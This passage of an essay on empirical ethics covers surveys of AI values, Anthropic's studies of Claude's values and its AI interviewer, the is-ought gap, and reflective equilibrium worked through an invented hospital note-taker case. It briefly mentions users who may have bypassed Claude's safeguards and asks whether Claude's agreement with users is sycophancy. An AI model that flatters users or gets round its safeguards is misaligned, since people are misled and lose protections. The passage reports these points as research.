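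Group averages also hide a lot of disagreement within each group. The type of system and people's background, including their sex, race, age, education and politics, together explained only 3–8% of the variation in answers about conflicting values. After Jakesch and colleagues controlled for these factors, practitioners did not differ significantly from the public on any of the five conflicts, though a sample of 140 could easily be too small to detect a modest difference. Liberals were more likely than others to put fairness ahead of performance, but people who had experienced discrimination were not. Hiring more people from groups that face discrimination would therefore not necessarily give a company a team that prioritizes fairness.

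Jakesch and colleagues warn that nobody can conclude from their data that safety *ought* to come before autonomy. They also did not find out how different groups understood the values, which is a serious limitation. Pols's nurses meant different things by autonomy, but they might all have rated it "extremely important" in a survey, and the researcher would have recorded agreement.

Practitioners rarely used these same twelve values when Roberts and Zarrin interviewed them, so people answering a survey may be ranking considerations they seldom use unprompted.

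Jakesch and colleagues propose a modest use for such results. Guidelines could require developers to justify a decision that goes against a widely held preference. For example, a team that put performance ahead of privacy would have to explain why, and might have a good reason.

### Values in Claude's conversations

Survey respondents judge imaginary systems. Companies that run chatbots also have records of real conversations, which allow researchers to study a model's values without giving it a fixed moral test. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, analysed 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 between users and Claude, the chatbot that their employer Anthropic develops. For reasons of scale and privacy, Claude models did most of the reading:

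1. They set aside conversations that mainly called for facts. This left 308,210 in which Claude's answer required judgement.
2. They labelled the values in Claude's answers. Huang and colleagues count as a value any normative consideration that appears to influence an answer. If a user complains that a job does not suit him and Claude suggests reshaping the role, for instance, the label might be "personal agency".
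3. They labelled the users' values, but only those that users had stated explicitly.
4. They classified how Claude's answer treated the user's values, from strong support to strong resistance.

This produced 3,307 different labels for Claude's values. The most common were "helpfulness", in 23.4% of the conversations, "professionalism" (22.9%) and "transparency" (17.4%). Other values appeared more often with particular subjects, such as "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. A few undesirable values such as "dominance" and "amorality" also appeared, mostly in about 0.01% of conversations, or some 30 in the whole sample. These cases helped Anthropic find users who may have bypassed the model's safeguards. A researcher who read a few hundred conversations closely would probably have missed them.

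| How Claude treated the user's values | Share of the 308,210 conversations |
|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% |
| Mild support | 14.5% |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6% |
| Reframing (redirecting towards another perspective) | 6.6% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% |
| No clear values to respond to | 35.7% |

Where the user's values were clear, Claude supported them in about two-thirds of conversations, reframed them in a tenth and resisted them in a twelfth. Reframing was most common in conversations about mental health and relationships. Strong resistance usually occurred when users wanted harmful or unethical content.

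These percentages depend on the instructions given to the labelling model. It found user values in 45% of conversations when asked to list explicitly stated values, but in 64% when asked to classify Claude's response to those values. Human reviewers agreed with 98.8% of the value labels they checked. That is reassuring, though accepting a plausible label is easier than coming up with the same one independently. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that Claude may be predisposed to find helpfulness in its own answers.

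Even an accurate label would not show that the advice was good. Claude might express "healthy boundaries" when it advises a woman to stop answering her sister's calls. Whether this is good advice depends on what the sister is like and what happens afterwards, but the record contains only the woman's side and ends with the chat. A South Korean user told Anthropic about confiding in Claude during a difficult time with a friend, because Claude understood. Someone labelling those conversations might well have found empathy and support, but the user came to regret confiding in Claude: "That's how I lost that friend".

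Huang and colleagues found that when Claude supported users' values, it expressed the same value as the user about a fifth of the time. They leave open whether this is appropriate responsiveness or sycophancy, a tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Telling the two apart would require knowing whether the user was right.

### Comparing models and languages

In July 2026 Anthropic published a successor to this research, *Claude's values across models and languages*. Researchers merged the 3,307 labels into 339 and applied them to 309,815 conversations with three newer models in 20 languages. They then looked for values that tended to occur together and summarised them as four axes: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigour, depth versus brevity, and candour versus execution (a polished, confident answer). They controlled for the task, the topic and the user's own values so that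 the results would not simply reflect what people in different countries ask about.

Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigour in English and Russian. Two people who show it the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, may therefore get different impressions of its quality. Among the models, Opus 4.7 was the most cautious and Sonnet 4.6 the warmest. The differences between models were small compared with those between conversations, and the four axes together captured only 15% of the variation. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models studied, also assigned the labels. Anthropic tested the method on 800 translated conversations but could not rule out that the labelling varies with language.

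Anthropic says it has not measured how these differences affect users and does not know how much of the variation is desirable. A Hindi speaker who gets an encouraging reply might discount it, expecting any adviser to begin that way, or might take it as approval and borrow money. An ethnographer could learn more about this by sitting with a few shopkeepers as they read Claude's replies than by analyzing another 300,000 conversations.

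Outside researchers have also begun to use such records. In spring 2026 Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each study about 250,000 conversations using their own questions. Claude answered each question for every conversation, and the teams saw only categories and percentages. A poorly worded question could produce misleading categories, which were hard to notice because nobody could read the conversations. The teams first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats that they could read. Some questions that worked well on WildChat still gave misleading results with Claude's users, who use it for different kinds of tasks.

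### Interviews conducted by AI

Researchers who study conversation records cannot ask people what they meant. In December 2025, Anthropic introduced Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude that interviews people by text (Anthropic, 2025). Researchers give it a goal and agree on a plan of questions with it. It then interviews each person for 10 to 15 minutes, adapting its questions to the answers, and helps analyse the transcripts. The first trial covered 1,250 professionals.

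The same month, a larger study was open to everyone with a Claude account, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes the results. The study asked people what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand. Many began with productivity but talked about something else when the program asked what that would make possible. A Colombian office worker said that AI had left them time to cook with their mother. A questionnaire without follow-up questions would probably have recorded only a wish to work faster.

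Claude sorted the answers by each person's main hope and all the worries they had mentioned. The most common main hope was to do better work (19%), and the most common worry was that AI is unreliable (27%). Hopes and fears often went together. People who valued AI's emotional support were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. The interviewer had asked about hopes first and then about developments that would go against them, which may have encouraged people to pair the two. Anthropic replies that the order of the questions alone would not explain why the link was much stronger for some topics than for others.

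All 80,508 people were active Claude users who had chosen to take part, and 67% of them viewed AI positively. Anthropic has also surveyed 52,000 members of the American public, and reports that only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. The two figures measure different things, but a company that listened only to its customers could easily miss that distrust.

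Cotter, De and Kumar (2026), in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions*, object that interviews of this kind produce qualitative data but are not qualitative inquiry. A human interviewer notices tone and demeanour, and can reflect on how her own background affects what people tell her. Someone who grew up poor, for example, may find it easier to discuss debt with an interviewer who did too. Cotter and colleagues argue that an AI system has no life history to share and cannot reflect on how it affects people's answers.

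The lack of a shared background may sometimes help. Several people in the large study said they valued AI because it did not judge them, and one student had told Claude things they could not tell their partner. Some people might therefore be more open about debt with an AI than with a human interviewer, while others might be less so. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people with debts to a human or an AI interviewer.

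*Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment of this kind with 41 university students, though not about debt. Some students chatted by text with trained but non-expert human interviewers, and others with an AI system. The AI asked more than twice as many questions and got about 65% more text from each student, but only students in the AI group skipped questions. *AInterviewer* (2026), which describes the software, reports that answers to human interviewers were rated slightly more specific (3.8 against 3.5 out of 5), but the difference could be due to chance. It concludes that the results are promising but do not show that the software can replace expert interviewers.

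Analysing more text does not necessarily give researchers more insight. Friese (2026), in *Interpretivism and AI*, distinguishes measuring meaning from interpreting it, and worries that researchers who count themes in large collections of text now describe their work as interpretation. She still thinks that research on digital life often needs counting. In one of her examples, Noortje Marres and her colleagues studied YouTube videos of test drives in self-driving cars. They first worked out what was going on in a small number of videos, then used software to analyse many more. Starting with close reading lets researchers base the categories they count on what they have seen people do.

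### What people say and what they do

Ethnographers object to the behavioural scientists' programme on more basic grounds, because the preferences people state out of context may not guide what they do. Anthropic's own studies contain some evidence for this. In the first trial of its interviewer, 65% of professionals said that AI mainly worked with them on tasks, and 35% said that it mainly did the tasks for them. In an earlier analysis of real conversations, 47% of tasks were collaborative and 49% were automated. Anthropic points out that the two samples differed and that people may rework Claude's output after the chat ends, so the professionals may have described their AI use accurately.

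Measures of what people do also depend on what researchers count. The Stanford team that Anthropic worked with found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted what Claude gave them. Someone who tells Claude exactly what to write and then edits the result might count as directing the work in the Stanford study but as automating the task in the other study.

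The interviews with people in creative professions are clearer, because the same people described both what they wanted and what they did. All 125 wanted to stay in control of their work, but many admitted that AI sometimes made the creative decisions. One artist described the split as "60% AI, 40% my ideas". A designer who relied on the stated preference would build a tool that leaves every choice to the artist, which the artist might not use.

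Conduct does not necessarily show what people value. The artist may let AI choose because a deadline is close, and later regret it. Another artist in the study feared having to keep using AI just to make a living. A company that treated this behaviour as a preference would build a tool that takes even more decisions away from artists, and their use of it would then seem to confirm the preference.

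Sometimes people want something that turns out to harm them. Bonnefon describes a study by Arnestad and colleagues in which people strongly preferred self-driving cars that let the driver take back control. But after a crash, having this option made people blame the machine less, even when no driver could have reacted in time. A manufacturer could therefore give customers the override they want and escape some of the blame for its own errors.

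Pols can ask about specific acts instead of relying on general statements because she was there to see them. An AI interviewer could do something similar with thousands of people if they let it see their earlier work with AI. It could ask a songwriter why she kept the second verse exactly as the AI wrote it. She might say that the verse was good, or that it was two in the morning and the client was waiting. But she would have to trust the company with her drafts and her reasons.

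## Whether facts about practice can support moral conclusions

Jakesch and colleagues found that majorities put safety ahead of autonomy in AI systems, but warned that this does not show that safety ought to come first. The same caution applies to interviews and fieldwork, because no moral conclusion follows from factual premises alone, a problem known as the is-ought gap. Some critics think the gap means empirical research cannot contribute to moral reasoning. Pols and some other ethnographers reply that their findings are not merely factual.

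### What the is-ought gap blocks

In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume remarked that writers on morality reason for a while about God or human affairs and then suddenly start saying what people ought to do. Later philosophers turned the remark into a rule, which some call Hume's Law. As an argument against empirical ethics, it goes like this:

1. A moral conclusion follows only from premises that include at least one moral premise.
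2. Research on a practice supplies only factual premises.
3. So no moral conclusion follows from research on a practice alone.
4. So research on a practice cannot help to support a moral conclusion.

Premises 1 and 2 imply statement 3, but statement 4 does not follow, because it drops the word "alone". Moral arguments usually need facts as well. Musschenga and van der Steen (1999) give the example of murder. To accuse a man of murder, one has to show that he killed on purpose, which a moral rule against murder cannot establish.

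Suppose a call centre installs AI software that listens to calls and scores staff for politeness. A researcher interviews the staff, and the manager reads her report and argues:

- Most staff accept this monitoring tool.
- So the tool is acceptable.

The is-ought gap blocks this inference. The manager needs a moral premise, such as "a monitoring tool is acceptable if most of the people it monitors accept it". This premise makes the argument valid but weak, because it would permit a tool that most staff like even if it marks down two colleagues who stammer. A more plausible premise is that a tool is acceptable if the people it monitors accept it freely, know what it records and all get fair scores. This premise requires more research, because nobody has yet asked whether staff fear losing shifts if they object, or checked how the software scores people who stammer. Until then, the manager's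 conclusion doesn't follow from the interviews.

Researchers can also respect the gap by drawing no moral conclusion. *Empirical research in medical ethics* (2012) criticises studies that do this, including a survey of 1,052 doctors in Vermont about physician-assisted suicide. The doctors' opinions on legalising it were polarised, and about half said they would take part if it became legal. The researchers concluded only that they had contributed to a deeper understanding of the issues. A legislator could use the figures to estimate whether patients would find a willing doctor, but would still have to decide whether patients ought to have that option.

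### Three alleged fallacies

Critics often conflate the is-ought problem with two other objections. *Empirical Ethics and Its Alleged Meta-Ethical Fallacies* (De Vries and Gordijn, 2009) treats the three separately.

The naturalistic fallacy is G. E. Moore's name for defining "good" in terms of natural properties. The call-centre manager would commit it by claiming that "acceptable" means "accepted by most staff". An ethnographer who reports what nurses treat as good is not defining "good".

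The fact-value distinction is the view that facts and values are different things. Some people take it to mean that science is free of values. Social scientists have long disputed this, among them the sociologist Adam Hedgecoe, as Corsico (2025) notes in *Is Hume's Law a valid argument against empirical bioethics?*

De Vries and Gordijn state the is-ought rule in two ways: no moral conclusion follows from non-moral premises alone, and no evaluative conclusion follows from descriptive premises alone. The versions differ because some evaluations are not moral. For example, "This software is good at detecting rudeness" is an evaluation, but it does not imply that a company ought to use the software.

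Corsico reports that De Vries and Gordijn conclude that the rule only tells people how to argue properly. Corsico agrees, and can name just one author, the philosopher John Harris, who vigorously uses Hume's passage to keep empirical research out of bioethics. But some philosophers, notably R. M. Hare, read more into the passage. They thought that moral statements are prescriptions, which cannot be true or false, and that a logical gulf therefore separates them from statements of fact. Corsico replies that this kind of view, called non-cognitivism, would undermine philosophical bioethics just as much as empirical bioethics, since both claim to provide moral knowledge.

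This is a good answer to a critic who practises ordinary philosophical ethics, but it does not show that non-cognitivism is false. Empirical ethicists may not need it to be false, because Hare's version of the rule requires at least one imperative among the premises but allows any number of facts. For example, "Do not deceive your staff", together with the finding that a call centre's notices hide what its software records, supports the conclusion "Change the notices".

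### Four ways facts can bear on norms

Researchers can test the factual premises of a moral argument. The Dutch euthanasia studies did this for one version of the slippery-slope argument, which has roughly this form:

1. If doctors may end a patient's life on request, they will eventually do so without an explicit request.
2. It is wrong to end a patient's life without an explicit request.
3. A country ought not to adopt a policy that leads to this wrong.
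4. So it ought not to let doctors end a patient's life on request.

Only the first premise is a prediction, and the Dutch findings contradicted it. This argument therefore fails even if opponents of euthanasia keep both moral premises. They might still oppose euthanasia because they think it wrong to kill a patient even on request. The findings also leave other slippery slopes untested, such as doctors granting requests for less and less serious suffering. As Willems and Pols point out, the studies provide hardly any information about what good care involves when a patient asks to die, apart from following the protocol.

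It can be harder to tell whether evidence supports a factual premise. *Death, treatment decisions and the permanent vegetative state* concerns patients who are awake but have permanently lost awareness. It uses the views of relatives and others as evidence about whether such patients are alive or dead, and only then draws conclusions about how to treat them. This avoids deriving an "ought" directly from people's opinions, but one still has to explain why those opinions are good evidence of what death is.

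Research can also reveal considerations that a theory leaves out. An ethicist who starts from autonomy will ask whether a pregnant woman consented to a prenatal test. In the study of chromosome testing that Willems and Pols describe, interviews showed that people first needed to discuss what the test was for. A woman could consent to every step without anyone having settled the test's purpose. The interviews did not settle it either, and the researchers did not intend them to.

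Hedgecoe's critique of bioethics suggests why ethicists overlook such things. He argues that they treat social and cultural factors as irrelevant, and assume that social reality divides into the same categories as their theories. For example, a theory that covers consent leads them to look for problems of consent. Hedgecoe wants bioethicists to base their questions on empirical research and to challenge their theories with evidence. His "critical bioethics" would still end in moral analysis, so he is not asking social scientists to replace philosophers.

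Findings can show what a principle means to people, or how it burdens them. Earp, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental philosophical bioethics and normative inference*, discuss experiments by Roseanna Sommers, who found that lay people tend to think someone can give meaningful consent even after being deceived. In medicine and other areas, the law treats such consent as invalid. The difference matters because juries sometimes have to decide whether a person consented, often without guidance on what the word means. Courts could instruct jurors better, legislators could change the law, or both the legal and lay concepts could change. Sommers's results do not determine which is best, because that depends on what the concept of consent is for. If it is meant to give people control over what happens to their bodies, there is a good case for keeping the legal concept and instructing jurors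 in it.

Treating washing as private can lead to harm, as it did for a man in Pols's washing study who developed lice after a year without washing his hair. A defender of privacy may think this harm is justified, but now has to take it into account.

Finally, researchers can examine how reliable people's moral judgements are. Cullity (2006), in *As You Were?*, thinks this is the most important question that research on moral judgement raises for philosophers: once we know what explains our moral experience, how far can we trust it? He considers the more radical answers overstated. Earp and colleagues set out a more limited argument, which they call debunking:

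1. A certain factor strongly influences a judgement.
2. A judgement under the strong influence of that factor is, to that extent, unreliable.
3. So the judgement is, to that extent, unreliable.

An experiment establishes the first premise, that a factor influences people's judgments. The second premise, that the factor ought not to matter, is normative. In one example, people watched the same video of a child having a finger pricked for a blood test. Those told that the child was called Samuel thought the child was in more pain than did those told the name was Samantha. Since the name has no bearing on how much a needle hurts, the result gives doctors a reason to distrust any impression that boys need more pain relief than girls for a comparable injury.

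Lay people judge whether a doctor killed a patient or let the patient die largely by whether the patient wished to die, whereas the standard distinction depends on whether the doctor acted or refrained from acting. Doctors and medical students made very similar judgements, so the lay view can't be dismissed as the result of knowing too little medicine. All three groups could still be mistaken for some other reason.

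Earp and colleagues also describe a strategy that gives some weight to any moral judgement the relevant people make consistently. For example, John Beverley and James Beebe asked people about a parent who could save a child by donating tissue. They held the parent responsible mainly because no one else could help, and much less because of the biological relationship. A philosopher who bases the duty on kinship would then have to explain why most people see it differently. The strategy helps the call-centre manager a little, since wide acceptance would count in the software's favour. But it only shifts the burden of proof, which the two colleagues who stammer could easily meet.

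*How Experience Confronts Ethics* (2009) argues that analytic moral philosophy lets facts help people apply norms but never challenge them, and that bioethicists must therefore break with it. The experiment with the video suggests that they don't need to. A hospital that gave boys more pain relief would have to rethink its policy, and the argument against that policy is an ordinary one with an empirical premise and a normative premise.

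### Is it already normative to describe what people value?

Willems and Pols make the stronger claim that the empirical turn in health care ethics rejects the distinction between descriptive and normative that comes from Hume, and that articulating the values in a practice is itself normative. If so, research supplies more than facts, and premise 2 of the argument against empirical ethics is false.

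One of their reasons is that a researcher's choice of subject is normative. That is true, but it does not turn her findings into moral premises. A historian may study slavery because she thinks it would be wrong to forget the victims, but the names and dates she finds are still facts.

Articulation produces factual statements about values, such as "the nurses on this ward treat privacy as good", though its subject makes it seem closer to moral reasoning. Making such a statement does not endorse the value, just as a journalist who reports that a judge ordered a man to pay damages does not order him to pay. Pols also says that many of the goods she studies are not moral ones. Carola's pleasure in playing the clarinet is a reason for her to spend less time on her diabetes, but showing that her doctor ought to stop lecturing her would require a further premise.

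Willems and Pols also argue that nurses and patients invent new values in the course of their work, as well as applying values from elsewhere. This is their best reason for doing fieldwork, since an ethicist might never think of these values without it. But people also invent bad values. Pols cites the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who describes how codes of honour sustained duelling, slavery and foot-binding even though people already knew the arguments against them. An ethnographer of duelling could describe its standards carefully, but her readers would still have to decide whether to admire them.

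Defenders of the stronger claim can point out that some words describe and judge at once. If an ethnographer writes that the staff neglected a patient, it follows that they did something wrong. But her description already contains a moral premise, which another observer could dispute by calling the same conduct respect for privacy. According to *Reflective Empiricism and Empirical Animal Ethics*, Molewijk and colleagues go further and reject any separation between purely normative and purely empirical claims. Jonathan Ives and Heather Draper, quoted in *Using symbiotic empirical ethics to explore the significance of relationships*, take the more defensible position that facts and values are not distinct in practice, but researchers still have to respect the is-ought gap.

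One version of Pols's claim passes this test. When Pols shows her account to the people she observed, a nurse may read that she has been treating washing as a skill that patients must not lose, and realise that she believes this. The nurse has then supplied the moral premise herself, and can draw conclusions about how to treat her patients. Her endorsement does not commit others to that premise, such as a patient who would rather have help or a health ministry that has to set standards for every ward.

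Researchers do not always notice when they need a moral premise. In *The Vagueness of Integrating the Empirical and the Normative*, Wangmo, Provoost and Mihailov (2023) interviewed 26 people, most of whom did empirical research in bioethics or on ethical topics. Some said that the empirical and normative parts of their work were intertwined from the start. Wangmo and colleagues question whether this counts as integration, the step where researchers combine findings and moral reasoning into a moral conclusion. Readers cannot check that step unless the researcher can say where it happens.

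### Unjust practices

A practice can be unjust even if everyone in it means well. Pols mentions that psychiatrists used to treat homosexuality as a mental illness, for which the Dutch psychiatric society has since apologised. An ethnographer in one of their clinics might have met kind doctors who believed they were relieving suffering. People adapt to injustice, so she might also have met patients who agreed that they were ill. Similarly, call-centre staff who have never worked without monitoring may accept it because they expect nothing better.

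Pols's answer, in *Towards an empirical ethics in care*, is to compare practices. A clinic that helped gay patients live well with their sexuality would have made a powerful contrast. Pols also recommends learning from the history of a practice, which can provide an alternative when every clinic today works the same way.

Researchers can also test whether people have adapted. They could promise a randomly chosen half of the call-centre staff that nobody will lose shifts for objecting, and tell them about a similar company that manages without the software. If far fewer people in that half accept the software, the original acceptance was poor evidence that it is fair. This is the same debunking argument, with the premise that acceptance out of fear or resignation should count for little. But the test would miss people who have adapted so deeply that neither the promise nor the example changes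 their answer.

### The status quo and relativism

Describing a practice can favour the way things are, even when the practice is just. *Social inclusion revisited* applies Pols's approach to sheltered institutions for people with intellectual disabilities. It describes the goods that people pursue there and explicitly does not judge whether such institutions are desirable. It aims to raise questions about what a good life could be for the residents. But a politician who wanted to keep the institutions open could quote the goods it describes and ignore the questions.

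Heeney (2016), in *An "Ethical Moment" in Data Sharing*, raises the objection that if ethics exists only in what people do, a researcher has no grounds for suggesting that they do anything else. She interviewed 49 people who set up or used genetic databases in the UK, and her solution is to look for moments when they themselves question what is ethical. For instance, a neurologist who was frustrated with research ethics committees saw good reason to keep looking for the cause of a patient's disease because the patient had clearly asked for this. A researcher who listens to such people finds criticism of the current rules within the practice. The researcher still has to decide whether the critic is right, since an ethics committee may have good reasons for slowing a neurologist down.

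Hedgecoe argues that bioethicists should be sceptical of clinicians and scientists as well as of one another. This is a useful corrective to Willems and Pols, who treat the people they observe as the experts in ethics. Experts can be wrong about their own work, as psychiatrists once were.

The objection that local standards lead to relativism concerns which standard to use when practices differ. If the standards of good care arise within each practice, the old psychiatric clinics may have been good by their own standards, and nobody outside them could say they were wrong.

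Some differences between practices do not raise this problem. A doctor who asks each patient whether relatives should hear the diagnosis follows the same principle whatever the patient answers. Earp and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which Ivars Neiders and Vilius Dranseika asked people at what stage of dying they would want doctors to declare them dead. Their preferences differed widely. This finding supports letting people choose among several definitions of death, but only if one agrees that people ought to have this choice. Because that premise applies to everyone, the conclusion is pluralist but not relativist.

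Pols is not a simple relativist either, because *Towards an empirical ethics in care* allows researchers to argue for the best possible care after comparing practices. But people in one practice can reject a standard taken from the other, and if the standard must come from outside both, then the standards that arise within practices are not enough. Pols can avoid this problem when the practices share an aim. If two wards both aim to help patients recover, researchers can compare how many do. But the reformed clinic and the old one disagreed about what recovery was and whether there was an illness to recover from. Settling that disagreement requires a moral premise about how to treat gay people, such as the human rights that Mager and colleagues uphold everywhere.

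### The researcher's own values

Researchers bring values to their work, and readers may not notice. *The risk of normative bias in reporting empirical research*, which concerns studies of prenatal screening, warns that policy-makers tend to see data as more objective and convincing than philosophical argument. A philosopher who writes that women ought to have a test invites disagreement, but a researcher who thinks the same can support that view using only true statements. For example, she could report in her summary that most women welcomed the test, and mention only in a late paragraph that few of those who refused it answered her questionnaire.

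The usual reply, which Pols also gives, is that researchers should declare their values. *The normative background of empirical-ethical research* (2015) argues that they should also choose an ethical theory openly, give reasons for the choice and fit it to the purpose of the study. A theory that gives clear instructions may be better suited to a study meant to guide a hospital's policy than to a study meant to find out what troubles its nurses.

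Openness about the choice of theory makes bias easier to see but does not remove it. A researcher could still look at her data, pick the theory that gives the answer she wanted, and openly report that choice. Choosing the theory before collecting the data would prevent this, but would also make it harder to learn from findings that the theory did not account for.

Philosophers who do no fieldwork have the same problem. Earp and colleagues point out that bioethicists have traditionally tested their principles against "our" intuitions about cases, which in practice usually meant the intuitions of bioethicists and other professionals. Surveying patients and nurses would at least show an ethicist which of her intuitions they do not share.

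## Methods for combining findings with moral reasoning

When a finding conflicts with a moral theory, someone has to decide which to change. Bert Molewijk and colleagues distinguish four ways of dividing authority between theory and data, summarised in *A systematic review of empirical bioethics methodologies* (Davies, Ives and Dunn, 2015).

A hospital buys an AI note-taker, a program that records what a doctor and a patient say to each other and drafts the medical notes. Under the hospital's rule of informed consent, staff must explain the recording and get the patient's agreement before it starts. A researcher sits in on 40 visits. In 25 of them, the doctor starts recording before anyone has asked the patient. What she does next depends on how she divides authority:

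- Theory has complete authority, and findings only support the factual premises of an argument. She counts 25 breaches of the rule and looks for ways to prevent them.
- Theory takes precedence, but researchers can use findings to refine it. She keeps the principle of informed consent and adds detail, such as who should ask and when.
- Theory and findings have equal authority, and researchers can reinterpret either in the light of the other. She has to consider that the doctors may be wrong and also that the rule may be.
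- Theory has no authority, and researchers reason only from the particulars. She compares the visits with one another and asks in which of them somebody wronged the patient.

### Who draws the conclusion

Davies and colleagues looked for published methods of combining social research with ethical reasoning to reach a moral conclusion. They found 32 in 33 publications and sorted them by who draws the conclusion. In a consultative method, the researcher collects people's views and experiences and then draws the conclusion alone. In a dialogical method, the researcher and participants reach the conclusion together. Of the 32 methods, 22 were consultative or dialogical, three combined the two or could use either, and seven fitted neither description.

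Eighteen of the 22 methods were consultative. Five of these used reflective equilibrium and five sought coherence in some other way. The remaining eight offered only what Davies and colleagues call a non-specific "thinking-through", so almost half of the consultative methods were unclear about the step that readers most need to check. Of these eight, four gave priority to data, one gave priority to theory, and three gave both equal weight.

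Consultative researchers often justify a conclusion by showing that it coheres with other things they have reason to believe. Dialogical researchers appeal to agreement. Some of them think that people who talk for long enough can reach a shared understanding of a situation, while others claim only that a fair, democratic procedure makes the result legitimate. A patient can therefore challenge a consultative researcher's conclusion by looking for a mistake in the reasoning, and a group's conclusion by asking who took part in the discussion.

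### Reflective equilibrium in the note-taker case

Reflective equilibrium means adjusting principles, judgements about cases and background beliefs to one another until they cohere. In the wide version, which many empirical ethicists use, the researcher also includes relevant facts and other people's moral experiences, and gives no element more authority than the others.

Suppose the researcher at the invented hospital begins with:

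- the principle that staff must get a patient's informed agreement before they record;
- the judgement that the hospital wronged Mr Hall, who mentioned his drinking before he learned that the program was on, and later found it in his notes;
- the judgement that nobody wronged Mrs Reid, whose doctor asked first and who said yes;
- the background belief that a patient can easily say no.

On her first pass, she compares the principle with what the doctors do. Because of the is-ought gap, their habit alone is no reason to change the principle, but they may have a good reason for it. They tell her that patients often mention the most important thing while they are still sitting down, and that the program would miss it if they asked first. One ethicist interviewed by Wangmo and colleagues said that if people on the front line consistently see a case differently, "Maybe I need to update my theory",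 or maybe something irrelevant is influencing their judgement. The researcher keeps the principle because a doctor can ask a patient to repeat a missed sentence, but Mr Hall cannot take back what he has said. She revises the practice so that doctors ask before they press the button.

Next she interviews patients whose doctors did ask first. Mrs Reid says she had waited four months for the appointment and agreed because she didn't want to seem difficult. On this second pass, the researcher gives up her judgement that Mrs Reid's visit was fine and her belief that patients can easily say no to their doctor. She now recommends that a receptionist ask instead, and tell patients that refusing will not affect their care.

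In the third pass, the researcher considers the case of Ms Cole, who agreed at reception to be recorded, came in about a sore wrist, and then told the doctor that her partner had twisted it. The doctor had followed the rule, but the researcher still thinks it was wrong to go on recording without checking again, because Ms Cole had agreed to a recording about a wrist and her partner sometimes reads her medical notes on her phone. The researcher looks for a flaw in this judgement and finds none, so she rewrites the principle. Patients must agree before the recording starts, be able to stop and delete it, and have a new chance to refuse if the conversation turns to something they could not have expected.

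On a fourth pass she finds no remaining conflict, so she has reached an equilibrium. It is provisional because a new case, such as a patient who arrives unconscious, could upset it.

Another researcher could use the same observations and reach a different conclusion. On the first pass, he might decide that informed consent matters for keeping a recording but not for making one. The program could then hold the first two minutes in memory and erase them unless the patient agreed. He would have revised the principle instead of the doctors' habit, and his views might be just as coherent. Davies and colleagues accept that equally careful thinkers can reach different conclusions. Wangmo and colleagues report the standard objection that reflective equilibrium is too indeterminate to guide action or to decide between conflicting views, and add that it leaves open how much weight to give data and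 theory.

The objection is strong, but the method does rule some things out. Both researchers would condemn what happened to Mr Hall, and each has given reasons that the other can dispute. Jonathan Ives's variant, reflexive balancing, leads to somewhat more definite conclusions because it gives certain principles extra weight at the start, much as a scientist keeps a null hypothesis until the evidence counts against it. These principles must still eventually be justified. If consent before recording were one of them, the second researcher would need a better reason to weaken it than the doctors' convenience.

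### Using findings to improve a theory

Lucy Frith's symbiotic empirical ethics also moves back and forth between theory and data, but researchers use it to develop ethical theory as well as to solve a problem. *Using symbiotic empirical ethics to explore the significance of relationships* applies its five steps to maternity and children's services in England during the Covid-19 pandemic:

1. Describe the circumstances. The researchers interviewed 11 senior managers and 26 health professionals, and held focus groups with staff and the public. A doctor for newborn babies described begging a hospital to admit a mother who had tested negative twice. Managers refused because she was in quarantine and her baby was not yet receiving end-of-life care. The baby died on its seventh day, and only then did she see it.
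2. Specify the relevant theories and principles. Clinical ethics tells staff to put their own patient first, while public health ethics tells them to protect the population.
3. Use theory to analyse the data. Staff accepted that infection control was crucial. Their distress came mostly from rules that kept families apart and left no room for professional judgement.
4. Build theory. The researchers argue that clinical ethics wrongly treats the patient as a separate individual, and should consider the "patient-in-relationships".
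5. Make a normative judgement. Hospitals should explicitly consider how a policy will affect relationships.

Interviews are a good way to learn what these families lost because of the rules, but they can't show whom the rules protected, because nobody knows who would otherwise have caught the virus. The researchers allow for this in their conclusion by asking hospitals to consider relationships without claiming that relationships always outweigh infection control. Philosophers had already argued for a more relational bioethics, and the researchers draw on their work, so the interviews seem to have supported and illustrated a theory more than they changed one. The researchers also acknowledge that relationships may matter more in maternity and children's care than elsewhere.

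### A stakeholder dialogue

*Ethics of access to newly approved expensive medical treatments* (Bomhof, Smids and colleagues, 2024) describes a dialogue in enough detail for others to copy it. In the Netherlands, health insurers do not have to pay for certain expensive new treatments while the authorities assess them and negotiate the price. The researchers held three discussions about whether patients should have access in the meantime. Each had seven or eight participants, including a doctor, a citizen, an insurer, a policymaker and representatives of patients and drug companies.

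Each participant received a sheet of arguments for and against three options: a third party pays, patients pay for themselves, or nobody gets the treatment. Participants put stickers on a poster to show what they thought of each option. They then discussed each option for about an hour, first stating their views, then questioning one another, and finally weighing the arguments. Afterwards they placed their stickers again, so the researchers could see whose views had changed.

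The invented hospital could use the same format. It might invite a doctor, a receptionist, two patients, an interpreter, a lawyer and someone from the company that sells the note-taker. The options would be to ask patients before recording, to record at once and delete the recording if the patient refuses, or to stop using the program. One patient says her doctor has looked at her instead of the keyboard for the first time in years. The other says he would never mention his depression with the program on. The interpreter says some patients hear about the recording only through her, and nobody has explained the program to her. The researcher had missed this in all her passes.

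The group agrees that receptionists should ask, that interpreters need training, and that a light should show when the program is on. Hospital staff are likely to follow this routine because some of them helped design it. But the group cannot agree on the moral question of whether a doctor may record first and delete later.

Different participants might have reached a different result. One method that Davies and colleagues reviewed begins with the group that others hear from least, which here might be patients who need an interpreter. Another recruits lay people with no stake in the matter, to keep out vested interests, and so would exclude both the supplier and the interpreter.

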